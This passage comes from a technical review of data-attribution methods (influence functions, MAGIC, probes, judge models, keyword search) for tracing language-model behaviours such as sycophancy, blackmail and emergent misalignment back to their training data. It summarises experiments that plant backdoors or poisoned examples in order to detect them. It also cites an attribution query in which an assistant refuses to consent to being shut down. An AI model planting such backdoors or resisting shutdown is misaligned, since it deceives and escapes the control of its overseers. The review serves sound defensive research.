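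A researcher can also delete the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with that of deleting the same number at random. This is closest to what a developer would do to fix a model, and it takes far fewer training runs than the LDS. However, a good result only shows that the top of the ranking contains some of the causes, and the rest may be further down.

### The fragility finding and the reply to it

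Koh and Liang's successful test of influence functions on a deep network used a model with only 2,600 parameters. Basu and colleagues tested whether the success would carry over to other networks, starting with a very small one that classified irises from flower measurements, for which they could compute the curvature matrix exactly. The estimates correlated with retraining results at 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but at 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. Since the curvature matrix was exact, a poor approximation of it cannot explain these failures. Basu and colleagues mainly blame the assumption that the weights respond linearly to a small change in the data, which fails when the loss curves sharply.

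Their conclusion that influence functions are "fragile" was influential, but not everyone accepted the diagnosis. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined how researchers validate the estimates.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) is the most important reply. It argues that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. Retraining starts from random weights, but the influence formula describes a small change to a model that has already finished training. Developers also usually stop training early, so some of the difference between a retrained model and the original may come from longer training rather than from the deleted example.

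Bae and colleagues call the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the finished weights and z the deleted example. The PBRF is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

D measures how far the new model's output on training example i differs from the finished model's output, so the first term keeps the outputs close to what they were. The second term favors weights that predict z worse, and the third, which comes from the damping term, keeps the weights close to θˢ. The result is the finished model with one example partly unlearned and as little else changed as possible.

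Influence estimates matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining from scratch. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, their rank correlation was 0.99 with the PBRF and 0.01 with retraining. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.76 and −0.06. These results rest on about 20 deletions per network, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. Grosse and colleagues later adopted the PBRF as the target for their work on large language models.

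Bae and colleagues seem right that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. An investigator looking for suspicious documents to read does not need to know exactly what retraining would do, but a developer who plans to filter the data and train a new model does. The PBRF starts from a model that already has the bad behaviour and penalises it for changing, so the developer cannot use it to determine whether the behaviour would have formed in the first place. A document might affect the behaviour a great deal early in training, when the behaviour is forming, and hardly at all once it is established.

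### How well the methods do on pretrained language models

The best recent figures for pretraining come from Dagli and colleagues, who pretrained four language models on up to 18.2 billion tokens. They used 256 subsets of the data to set the LDS targets and averaged the scores over 500 test queries:

| Method | Basis of the score | 286 million parameters | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
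|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE | General text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGra | Projected gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep | Embeddings trained to predict influence | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
| STRIDE | Simulated training on subsets | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE, Dagli and colleagues' own method, scores highest at every model size, but a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. LoGra, a gradient method, does only slightly better than counting shared words, which does not use the model at all. LoGra's score for the largest model needs some caution, because they also say that the method could not run to completion at that size. The scores do not fall as the models grow, which is mildly encouraging, but the largest model has 1.38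 billion parameters and frontier models are much larger.

Even when the LDS is low, the highest scores may still point to the right text. *Under the Influence* tests this by removing data with a known property. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction. One construction was words like "anymore" after a negative. Removing it from the largest corpus cut accuracy on test sentences from 86% to 54%, about chance. For the test sentences that only the full model got right, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction.

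The results depended heavily on the grammatical construction being searched for. With the largest corpus, up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right construction for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the other results were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Keyword search got a perfect score on reflexives but did worse than the best attribution method on most of the other tests.

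For two of the four constructions, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough, and the method had to use the difference in scores between a correct sentence and a matched incorrect one. A safety investigator would similarly do better with a good and a bad response to the same prompt that differ only in the trait being investigated.

The researchers also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. At most 35% of the top results mentioned both halves of the fact. Models trained without any sentence that mentioned both halves still knew more than half of the facts the full model knew. They may have pieced these facts together from indirect evidence, or guessed them from the kinds of answers that are common. Either way, an attribution method had no clear set of source documents to find, so the researchers excluded these facts from the test. They had chosen the grammatical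 constructions because specific sentences were likely to be responsible for them. The experiment is therefore a good test for concentrated causes, and its success rates probably overstate how well the same methods would do on a diffuse failure. It also used a single training run for each setting and scored a sample of 5 million sentences.

### Where the errors come from

Bae and colleagues measured several sources of error separately. For most networks, the errors from approximating the curvature and from treating the response as linear were at least ten times smaller than the gap between the PBRF and retraining. Better curvature matrices alone therefore won't make influence functions predict retraining, but they are still worth having. In *Under the Influence*, K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC) did best on all four grammatical constructions, and a method with no curvature correction was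 consistently the weakest.

Methods that follow the training run don't assume that training reached a minimum, but they have to describe each step correctly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing methods often fail to do this because they assume plain gradient descent. Nearly all modern models train with AdamW, an optimizer that also uses past gradients and rescales each weight's update. Deng and colleagues corrected the formula and compared its estimates with the effect of removing an example from a single training step and replaying the rest of the run. For GPT-2, at a typical setting, the correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73.

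The remaining error depends mostly on the learning rate and on how much training follows the example. With Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 at a very low learning rate but only 0.28 when the rate was twelve times higher. Each training step adds a small error, and these errors accumulate over the rest of the run. The estimates should therefore be more accurate for an example in a short fine-tuning run than for one from the first week of pretraining.

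Random variation between training runs limits every method. If f is the result of a retraining run and f̂ is the prediction, the expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. The second is the variation between runs on identical data, which no document's attribution score can predict. If half of the variance in a test's results comes from this randomness, even a perfect method's estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured results. Some of the low scores on pretrained models may therefore reflect noisy measurements. Averaging several runs for each deletion reduces the noise but takes several times as much compute.

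Another problem is that methods favour text that looks like the query. The clearest example is Yu and colleagues' decoys, which copied the format of the test questions and made TRAK fail almost completely. Dagli and colleagues found a related problem when they planted benchmark questions in a model's training data. AirRep found 90% of the planted copies that the model had memorised and 94% of those it had not, so its success did not depend on whether a copy had affected the model. Dagli and colleagues also tested SafeRLHF, a fine-tuning dataset about safety, where plain word matching scored 0.25, the same as LoGra. STRIDE and AirRep did better there, at 0.40 and 0.46, though these figures come from only five subsets.

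Some of this bias comes from a detail of the calculation, which Yu and colleagues found by changing one property of their invented dataset at a time. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The number of different facts mattered much less. When Yu and colleagues looked at individual tokens, they found that the evidence for a fact was usually in just a few of them, and that the standard training loss gave those tokens very little weight. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient of the standard loss is

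∇L = (1 − p) ∇L′,

where L′ = −log[p / (1 − p)] is an alternative called the negative log-odds. Once the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the alternative one. The tokens that teach the fact almost disappear from the score, and the surrounding filler dominates.

Yu and colleagues fixed this by switching to the log-odds gradient and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with decoys and 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised a basic gradient method's recovery rate from 1% to 100%, while either change alone achieved 30% to 35%. The log-odds gradient also improved results on an older benchmark that checks the rankings by retraining. This suggests that some of attribution's poor results reflect fixable mistakes. It is less clear that counting only the top ten tokens would help with flattery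 or blackmail, where the relevant evidence may be spread over a whole response.

These experiments provide less evidence about gradient projection. *Under the Influence* compressed the gradients for all three of its methods, so its comparison shows the value of a curvature correction but not how much compression degrades the estimates.

The last source of error is the assumption that effects add up. To predict what happens when a developer deletes a group of examples, these methods sum the individual scores:

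Δ(S) ≈ Σ Δ({z}), for all z in S.

Basu and colleagues cite a 2019 study of group effects by Koh and colleagues as evidence that influence functions remain accurate for fairly large changes when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Neural networks don't have convex losses, and in Bae and colleagues' experiments on a small digit-reading network, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data. The LDS can miss this problem if the random subsets are small. A developer trying to remove a behaviour would delete the examples with the strongest estimated effects in the same direction, and interactions between examples are likely to matter most in that case.

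### Computing influence through the whole training run

MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids most of these errors by differentiating through the training run itself. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, where 1 means that it counts normally and 0 means that it is absent. Training is then a long calculation that turns the weights w into a finished model and a measured behaviour f(w). MAGIC computes the derivative of f with respect to every wᵢ as follows:

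1. It computes how the behaviour depends on the model's final parameters.
2. It goes back one training step and restores the model, the optimizer's memory and the batch of examples from that step.
3. It calculates how the behaviour would change if each example in the batch had counted slightly more, and adds the result to that example's total.
4. It carries the derivative back through the optimizer's update and repeats the process until it reaches the start of the run.

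MAGIC follows the real optimizer, so it does not have the mismatch that Deng and colleagues found. It also doesn't require approximating a curvature matrix or assuming that training reached a minimum. Saving the model at every step would take too much storage, so the software saves only a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

The predictions are good. Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained the model, and measured the loss on individual test examples. For an image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than chance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test with 300 retrained models for each deletion size. The LDS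 was above 0.99 for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories. On images, it was 0.91 when 1% of the data was deleted and 0.78 when 5% was. Ilyas co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent replication.

Some of this success depends on how the test defines retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same data always produces the same model. This removes the error from random variation between runs, which no method can predict. They defend this as the right setup for asking why one particular model behaves as it does, which is what someone investigating a misbehaving model wants to know. A developer who plans to train a replacement with a new random seed wants the average over many seeds. MAGIC can estimate that too, but it needs a separate calculation for each seed.

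Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a small and regular effect on the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the technique behind MAGIC, describes how to modify them and applies the technique to models of up to 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler option: train normally for a few hundred steps and attribute only what comes afterwards. This misses whatever the model learned in those first steps. Both options require the developer to plan ahead, so neither helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

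The greatest obstacle is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. A query took 15 minutes for the image classifier, but would cost between $8 million and $14 million for Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model if the ratio held at that scale. Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation among many queries. With 100 passes through training for 500 queries, their best method reached an LDS of 0.55 on the stories and 0.45 on images, far below the full version of MAGIC but well above simpler ways of sharing the passes.

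The computation needed per query may be less of an obstacle for safety work. Chen and colleagues point out that a single pass can measure any weighted combination of queries, because differentiation is linear. An investigator who wants to explain a model's average tendency to flatter, measured over 500 prompts, therefore needs one pass instead of 500. That makes MAGIC practical for fine-tuning runs, where Quirke and colleagues have already used it on a 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that it works for pretraining a large model.

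### Would perfect estimates find a diffuse cause?

The answer depends on why no single example is responsible. Better estimates would largely solve the easier case, in which many examples each contribute a little and their contributions add up. Suppose 10,000 responses each raise the blackmail rate by 0.004 percentage points, for a total of 40 points. Leave-one-out retraining could never detect an effect that small, but accurate scores could. The investigator could add up the scores by source and discover, for example, that most of the effect came from one dataset. Individual scores would not have to be very precise, as long as their errors were mostly independent and cancelled out in the total.

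Attribution scores would help much less if the examples were interchangeable. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, a random 5% of the bad career advice caused as much misalignment as all of it. MAGIC estimates the effect of small changes to the full dataset, and here those changes have almost no effect. Even perfectly accurate scores would therefore add up to almost nothing, although deleting all the bad advice would prevent the misalignment. A more sensitive measure might work better, such as the probability the model assigns to a particular bad answer, which can keep changing after the overall rate of misaligned answers has levelled off. But MAGIC's high LDS figures come from deleting small random subsets, so they don't guarantee that it can predict the effect of deleting most of the data.

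Before computing any attribution scores, a developer can fine-tune the model on random halves, quarters and tenths of the data to see whether the behaviour shrinks in proportion. If it does, accurate attribution is worth the effort. If the behaviour stays the same down to a small fraction of the data, the developer would learn more from removing or replacing whole categories of data than from ranking individual examples more accurately.

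## Do probes and judge models find causes better than gradients do?

Probes and LLM judges can rank training data without estimating how each example changed the model's weights. A probe compares each example's activations (the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next) with a direction that corresponds to a trait. An LLM judge is a language model that scores each example against a written description of the behaviour. Both can search for a trait such as sycophancy rather than a single sycophantic reply. In several tests they have matched or beaten gradient methods, but it is debatable whether they find the examples that cause a trait or only those that display it.

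### Why one output is a poor query

Kowal and colleagues give an example of how a single output can mislead an attribution method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of ordinary answers and biased or conspiratorial opinions, then asked it how to get revenge on someone. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy concerns and freedom-of-speech laws. To see which kinds of training text received the highest attribution scores, the researchers grouped the data with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often label. With standard influence functions, the features that scored highest were for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

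This result is unsurprising given the influence formula. The query gradient covers every token of the response, and only some of those tokens relate to violence, so a training example also gets credit for making a phrase like "privacy concerns" more likely. Using a few more responses doesn't seem to help much, since results were similar with one query and with five.

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, replaces the output with a direction in activation space. Researchers can find such a direction by averaging the activations over responses that show a trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't. The paper uses directions for "evil" and sycophancy from Anthropic's work on persona vectors. For the revenge question, Concept Influence identified features for slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality, which were active almost only in the bad half of the training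 data.

### From influence to a plain probe score

Let v be the direction and a(x) the activations at a chosen layer when the model processes a test response x. The strength of the trait is the dot product f(x) = v · a(x). Concept Influence uses f as the behaviour φ in the ordinary influence formula. Leaving out the constant 1/N, the score of training example z is

score(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This still requires a gradient for every training example and an approximation of the curvature matrix H, so it saves no computation. Kowal and colleagues then simplify it in five steps:

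1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves −∇f(x)ᵀ ∇L(z).
2. Split both gradients at the chosen layer. If J describes how the activations depend on the weights, and g(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, the score becomes −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z).
3. Replace J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix as well, which leaves −v · g(z). The test response has now dropped out of the formula.
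4. Approximate −g(z), the direction in which training pushes the activations, by the difference between the activations for the training response y and those for the response y′ that the model would have written itself. The score is now v · [a(y) − a(y′)], called the projection difference.
5. Drop y′. What remains is v · a(y), a plain probe score, which the researchers call Vector Filter.

The researchers describe the last two scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is generous, because step 3 assumes that a push on the activations for one text carries over unchanged to every other text, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the resulting error is small. They also found that the two scores agreed more with Concept Influence than with standard influence functions, and they suspect that probes and gradients measure different things.

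Step 5 has a practical drawback. If a training response is sycophantic but the model would have written something equally sycophantic anyway, training on it changes little. Its projection difference is therefore near zero, even though its plain probe score is high.

### Tests of Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets, on opinions, medical advice, code and school maths, and half the answers in each were bad. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the model, and had an LLM judge rate its answers for evil or sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. These tests measure real effects on the model, but the task is easier with half-bad datasets than it would be in a real investigation.

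Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on every dataset. The probes were competitive when the training data resembled the trait in question, and projection difference reduced Qwen's sycophancy the most on two of the datasets. But the plain probe sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where the bad examples were wrong answers that don't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model worse in other ways.

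Training on the top-ranked examples could also strengthen a trait. Kowal and colleagues report that Qwen's evil score rose from about 1 when it trained on all the code examples to around 10 when it trained only on those that attribution ranked as most influential.

The researchers also tested OpenAssistant Conversations, a real post-training dataset in which 2–3% of the messages are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on an instruction-following benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that the plain probe rated safest, the model still scored 67 on the benchmark, and its evil score was 0.8. This is a useful result for a method that takes little compute, but the choice of examples may not explain all of it. Evil scores rose with the amount of data, so training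 on any 5% might have kept the evil score closer to its original level. Training on a random 5% would show how much the probe contributed.

The researchers advertise a speed-up of about 20 times, but that figure is for the plain probe, not Concept Influence. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the probe, 142 with projection difference, 1,161 with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence. These times exclude fitting the curvature matrix, so the probe's full advantage was larger. But computing a gradient takes only about three times as many operations as running the model on the text, so much of the gap probably comes from handling large gradients and from the software. A faster gradient library would narrow it.

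A probe also requires the investigator to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues tested a possible way around this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with a planted backdoor. They compared the model's features before and after the backdoor training and used the new ones as queries. This ranked the planted examples very highly (an average precision of about 0.95) without any information about the trigger. However, a backdoor in a tiny model is much easier to trace than a general tendency to flatter.

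### Gradients of activations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes representation-gradient tracing (RepT), a method between probes and full gradients. It computes gradients with respect to the activations at one layer instead of all the model's weights, so each gradient contains thousands of numbers rather than billions.

The investigator uses a small set of examples to choose a layer, usually the one whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it. At that layer, RepT joins two vectors for each training example, the activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. The activations summarise the request, and the gradient describes how the model would have to change to begin the given response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its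 joined vector and that of the bad output.

Li and colleagues hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the mixture. For Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of RepT's top 100 results were harmful examples. The next best method, LESS, which compares compressed gradients and corrects for the optimizer, scored 42.5%. In a backdoor test that poisoned 5% of the data, RepT was again almost perfect, while the gradient methods scored between 4% and 9%, close to random selection.

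How much time RepT saves over LESS depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. With a LoRA adapter, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56. With full fine-tuning, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140.

These tests are easier than they look because they count how many planted examples a method finds, without removing them and retraining the model. In the backdoor test, the trigger appears in the query and in every poisoned prompt, so comparing prompts may be enough to find many of the poisoned examples. RepT also still starts from a single output. Its focus on the first token of the response probably suits harmful requests, where that token often determines whether the model refuses or complies. It may suit sycophancy less well, because flattery can begin anywhere in an answer.

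### What a judge needs

An LLM judge needs only the text of the training data and a description of the behaviour, so outsiders without the model's weights can use it on any dataset they can read. The table compares the requirements of each method.

| Method | Query | Work for each training example |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Words | Count matching words |
| LLM judge | Written description | Have a language model read and score the text |
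| Plain probe | Direction in activation space | Run the model on the text |
| Projection difference | Direction in activation space | Generate the model's own response and run the model on both |
| RepT | A bad output | Compute a gradient for one layer's activations |
| Concept Influence | Direction and test responses | Compute a gradient for the weights and apply the curvature matrix |

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared a judge model, the gradient-based method LESS and a probe on 378,341 preference pairs from the training of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. The judge rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair and ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response was. The judge cost $500, LESS $320 and the probe $30. When they removed each method's top 3,000 pairs and retrained the model, the judge and LESS reduced an unwanted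 behaviour more than the probe did. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe did best. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become noisy further down the ranking, while similarity in activation space remains meaningful.

The $30 leaves out the cost of building the probe. Xiao and Aranguri used a language model to write 8,000 prompts. They ran each prompt with and without a formatting instruction on two versions of OLMo 2, sampled 100 responses each time, and had a judge grade the responses, about 3.2 million in all. They kept only 150 of the prompts, which LESS also used. If grading a response cost as much as it did in the $500 ranking, the grading alone would have cost about $2,000. Ranking with the judge required only an instruction to rate toxicity, so it may have been the cheapest method overall.

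A judge's weakness is that its results depend on how the investigator describes the unwanted behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also tried a judge that rated both the toxicity of each response and how well it followed instructions, because the unwanted behaviour involved both. This closer description improved results in some retraining tests and worsened them in others, so an investigator can't assume that a more precise description will produce a better list.

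### The record of keyword search

BM25, a standard keyword search formula, scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the document's length. The search takes almost no compute and doesn't use the model, so an attribution method that needs far more compute should beat it.

Keyword search has often beaten gradient methods and embedding search at finding the documents behind a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), untuned BM25, a keyword search method, did better than carefully optimised versions of TracIn, a gradient method, and of an embedding search. *DATE-LM* repeated the comparison on data from the same benchmark, with ten supporting examples for each of 285 facts. For Pythia-1B, a small open model, BM25 ranked 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50,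 compared with 23% for the best gradient method and 13% for EK-FAC.

BM25 loses on other tests, including *DATE-LM*'s main fact-tracing task. Yu and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to benchmarks that differ in several ways at once, such as the training text and the wording of the queries. Wording alone can matter a great deal. In *Under the Influence*, BM25 did worse than the gradient methods on facts when the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between a true statement and a false one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only the country names are left to search for. BM25 improved substantially when the query was just the true statement.

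Some of its lead also comes from faults that Yu and colleagues correct with a log-odds gradient and top-token scoring. In a retraining test on the older benchmark, removing the documents EK-FAC chose lowered factual accuracy by 30% without these two changes and by 46% with them.

### Displaying a trait and causing it

A more basic problem with BM25's wins is that the benchmarks usually count a document as correct if it states the fact, but a model can learn a fact from documents that don't state it. *Under the Influence* took facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia and examined the ten highest-scoring sentences for each. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Some of these results are errors. For example, the scoring method favoured very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But others may be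 real causes, because frequent mentions of Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital. A keyword search that ignored these sentences would score better on the benchmark even if they were real causes.

The same objection applies to judges and probes. A judge asked for examples of sycophancy returns sycophantic text, some of which may have had no effect because the model already behaved that way. The judge may miss text that did have an effect but doesn't look sycophantic, just as the refusals that contributed to blackmail in Google DeepMind's experiments didn't look like blackmail. It would also give the same scores if the developer had trained a different model on the data.

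Using a judge to check attribution results can hide this problem. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an influence method that needs fewer computing resources, used a judge to rate the relevance of retrieved examples to 1,000 queries for each model. It warns that these ratings do not directly measure causal influence, and adds a test that trains the model a little on the retrieved examples and measures the effect on its output. Without such a test, a method that retrieves relevant-looking text would appear to work whether or not that text influenced the output.

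The objection also applies to gradient methods, which favoured resemblance in the decoy experiments. More importantly, removing the examples that judges and probes select has changed real models' behaviour. In ordinary data, examples that display a trait often help cause it, though not always.

Redundancy may even favour judges and probes. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, accurate attribution scores would be close to zero for the bad career advice, but a judge would mark nearly all 5,900 examples as bad, and the developer could delete them. The judge's list would be more useful, although the judge measures causal influence less directly. This works only if the responsible examples share something that the judge or probe can detect.

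### Comparing methods by the decisions they improve

In a position paper on pretraining that reports no new experiments, Matlin and colleagues argue that a method should be judged mainly by whether it leads to better decisions about data. They note that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it describes, while a general property of harmful or helpful documents can be tested on new data. They therefore want researchers to use attribution to discover such properties and turn them into filters.

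Matlin and colleagues outline a possible test. Researchers would compute attribution scores on one set of documents, perhaps 10 billion tokens, and use them to identify a property worth filtering for. They would then apply the filter to a separate set of 20 billion tokens without computing new scores. Competing approaches, such as simple classifiers, would get the same total budget, including the part used to discover the property through attribution. That budget could go toward more training data or trying more mixtures of sources. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if filters derived from attribution do not outperform these approaches.

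Evidence that a document contributed to a behaviour doesn't show that removing similar documents will help the next model, and if removing them does help, that doesn't prove the original explanation was right. For instance, a developer could successfully filter out toxic text with a judge model and still be wrong about why the model had become harmful.

A developer investigating a safety failure would compare the methods by how often the model behaves unsafely after retraining and how much ability it loses. Cost matters less when the dataset is small. At Xiao and Aranguri's prices, judging a million post-training responses would cost about $660, and the earlier estimate for scoring them with EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model was $1,600. A developer can afford to try both, and should spend most of the budget on retraining to find out which method's list works.

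At pretraining scale, a judge loses much of its price advantage. Having it read all 7.3 billion sequences of the hypothetical frontier corpus would cost around $10 million if each sequence cost as much as one preference pair, compared with $12 million for EK-FAC. A developer could instead have the judge label a sample and train a cheap classifier on those labels. The developer could also train the same kind of classifier on attribution scores, which might be worth the extra effort if they revealed harmful sources that a judge would label harmless.

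## What happens when thousands of examples each contribute a little?

When thousands of examples contribute to a behaviour, deleting any one of them may have no effect because the rest are enough to produce it. Or each may have a real effect that is far too small to measure. Simple arithmetic shows how serious both problems are and what we can conclude from a failed filtering experiment.

### Redundancy

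Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 25,000 examples, 20,000 of which carry a trait, and any 5,000 carriers are enough to teach it in full. Deleting one carrier leaves 19,999, so every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. Deleting 2,500 examples also has no effect, even if a perfect filter picks only carriers, because 17,500 carriers remain.

The trait weakens only after the developer has deleted more than 15,000 carriers. That is 60% of the dataset with a perfect filter. Random deletion also hits examples that don't carry the trait, so it has to remove 75%. With n examples, c carriers and k carriers needed to teach the trait, the numbers of deletions are

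perfect filter: c − k

random deletion: n(c − k)/c, on average.

Random deletion must remove n/c times as much data as a perfect filter to eliminate the trait, or 1.25 times as much in this example. A perfect filter therefore beats random deletion only if the developer deletes between 60% and 75% of the data. Below that range neither has any effect, and above it both remove the trait. A method that does no better than random deletion at 10% could still rank examples very well.

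Random deletion is much less efficient when a trait is rare. If only 50 of the 25,000 examples carry the trait, random deletion has to remove 500 times as many examples as a perfect filter would, and even a mediocre filter should do better than chance.

Real traits probably don't have such a sharp threshold, although Paulo and colleagues found something close to one with career advice, where a random 5% of the data worked as well as all of it. The problem may also get worse as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for a backdoor stayed roughly constant as the training data grew. If the same is true of a trait, a dataset of 2.5 million examples might have 2 million carriers, with 5,000 still enough to produce the trait. A filter would then have to catch more than 99.75% of the carriers to prevent it. One that missed 1% would leave 20,000, four times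 as many as it takes.

### Noise

Now suppose that nothing is redundant and the contributions simply add up, but each one is tiny. One example raises the rate of a behaviour by one in a million. Because of random seeds, the rate also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Averaging n runs reduces this noise to 0.02/√n, so shrinking it to the size of the effect takes

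n = (0.02 / 0.000001)² = 400 million

retrainings. Even then the noise is as large as the effect. To compare runs with and without the example, and find a difference of two standard errors, a researcher would need about 3.2 billion runs of each kind.

Groups of examples are much easier to test than single examples because the number of training runs needed falls with the square of the effect size. Deleting 10,000 such examples together lowers the rate by one percentage point, which 32 runs with the examples and 32 without could detect. But the researcher needs a way to choose which 10,000 to delete.

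Gradient methods do not retrain the model, so this noise doesn't enter their scores directly, but it does make the individual scores impossible to check. If a method scores one example at plus one in a million and another at minus one in a million, no feasible experiment could show whether the signs are correct.

Concentrated influence is far easier to measure. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found 1,015 pairs of images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, where one training image strongly affected a model's accuracy on one test image. The researchers trained a network 100 times on the full training set and 100 times without the training images from those pairs. Average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and each figure varied by about a quarter of a point between runs. The 2.54-point drop was roughly ten times that variation, so a handful of runs would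 have revealed it. The test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 points of the drop.

### How widely influence is spread in pretraining data

Language models seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million pretraining sequences and looked at the 500 with the most influence on each of several responses. For most responses, the scores in this tail followed a power law,

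P(influence > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α),

where x_min is the score at which the tail begins. For the response in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, α was 2.28, so sequences with at least twice a given influence were about five times rarer.

In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This distribution is very uneven, but 1% of 5 million sequences is still 50,000, and the remaining sequences held 48% to 88% of the influence. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure and suspect it understates the concentration. It ignores negative scores. If many sequences push the model in random directions that largely cancel out, the measure counts the positive half of that noise as real influence.

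The sizes of the scores are more informative. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. For the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight responses they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A full response contains much more information than such scores could account for, so they concluded that the model had learned these responses from many examples together.

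Influence may be spread even more thinly in larger models. In one query, an assistant rejects a plan to trade a little harm for extra helpfulness. The most influential training sequence for that query scored 0.681 in an 810-million-parameter model and 0.126 in a 52-billion-parameter model. For a simple factual completion about inflation, the top scores were 0.122 and 0.055. Two examples don't establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, tracing failures in frontier models would be harder.

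*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems for each model, and divided every score by the information content of the answer so that long and short answers were comparable. Individual documents usually had less influence on the maths solutions than on the factual answers. For the smaller model, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the maths problems. For the larger model, they contained the answer to 30% of the factual questions and none of the maths problems.

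The maths solutions seemed to depend on documents that explained the method. A document that influenced one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence the others too, and many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope in code or with a formula. For the 35-billion-parameter model, such documents appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope problems. So an ability that depends a little on many documents can still have a recognisable kind of source, and an investigator could find it by comparing scores across many queries. This would help with a safety failure only if the responsible texts shared a feature as obvious as a slope formula.

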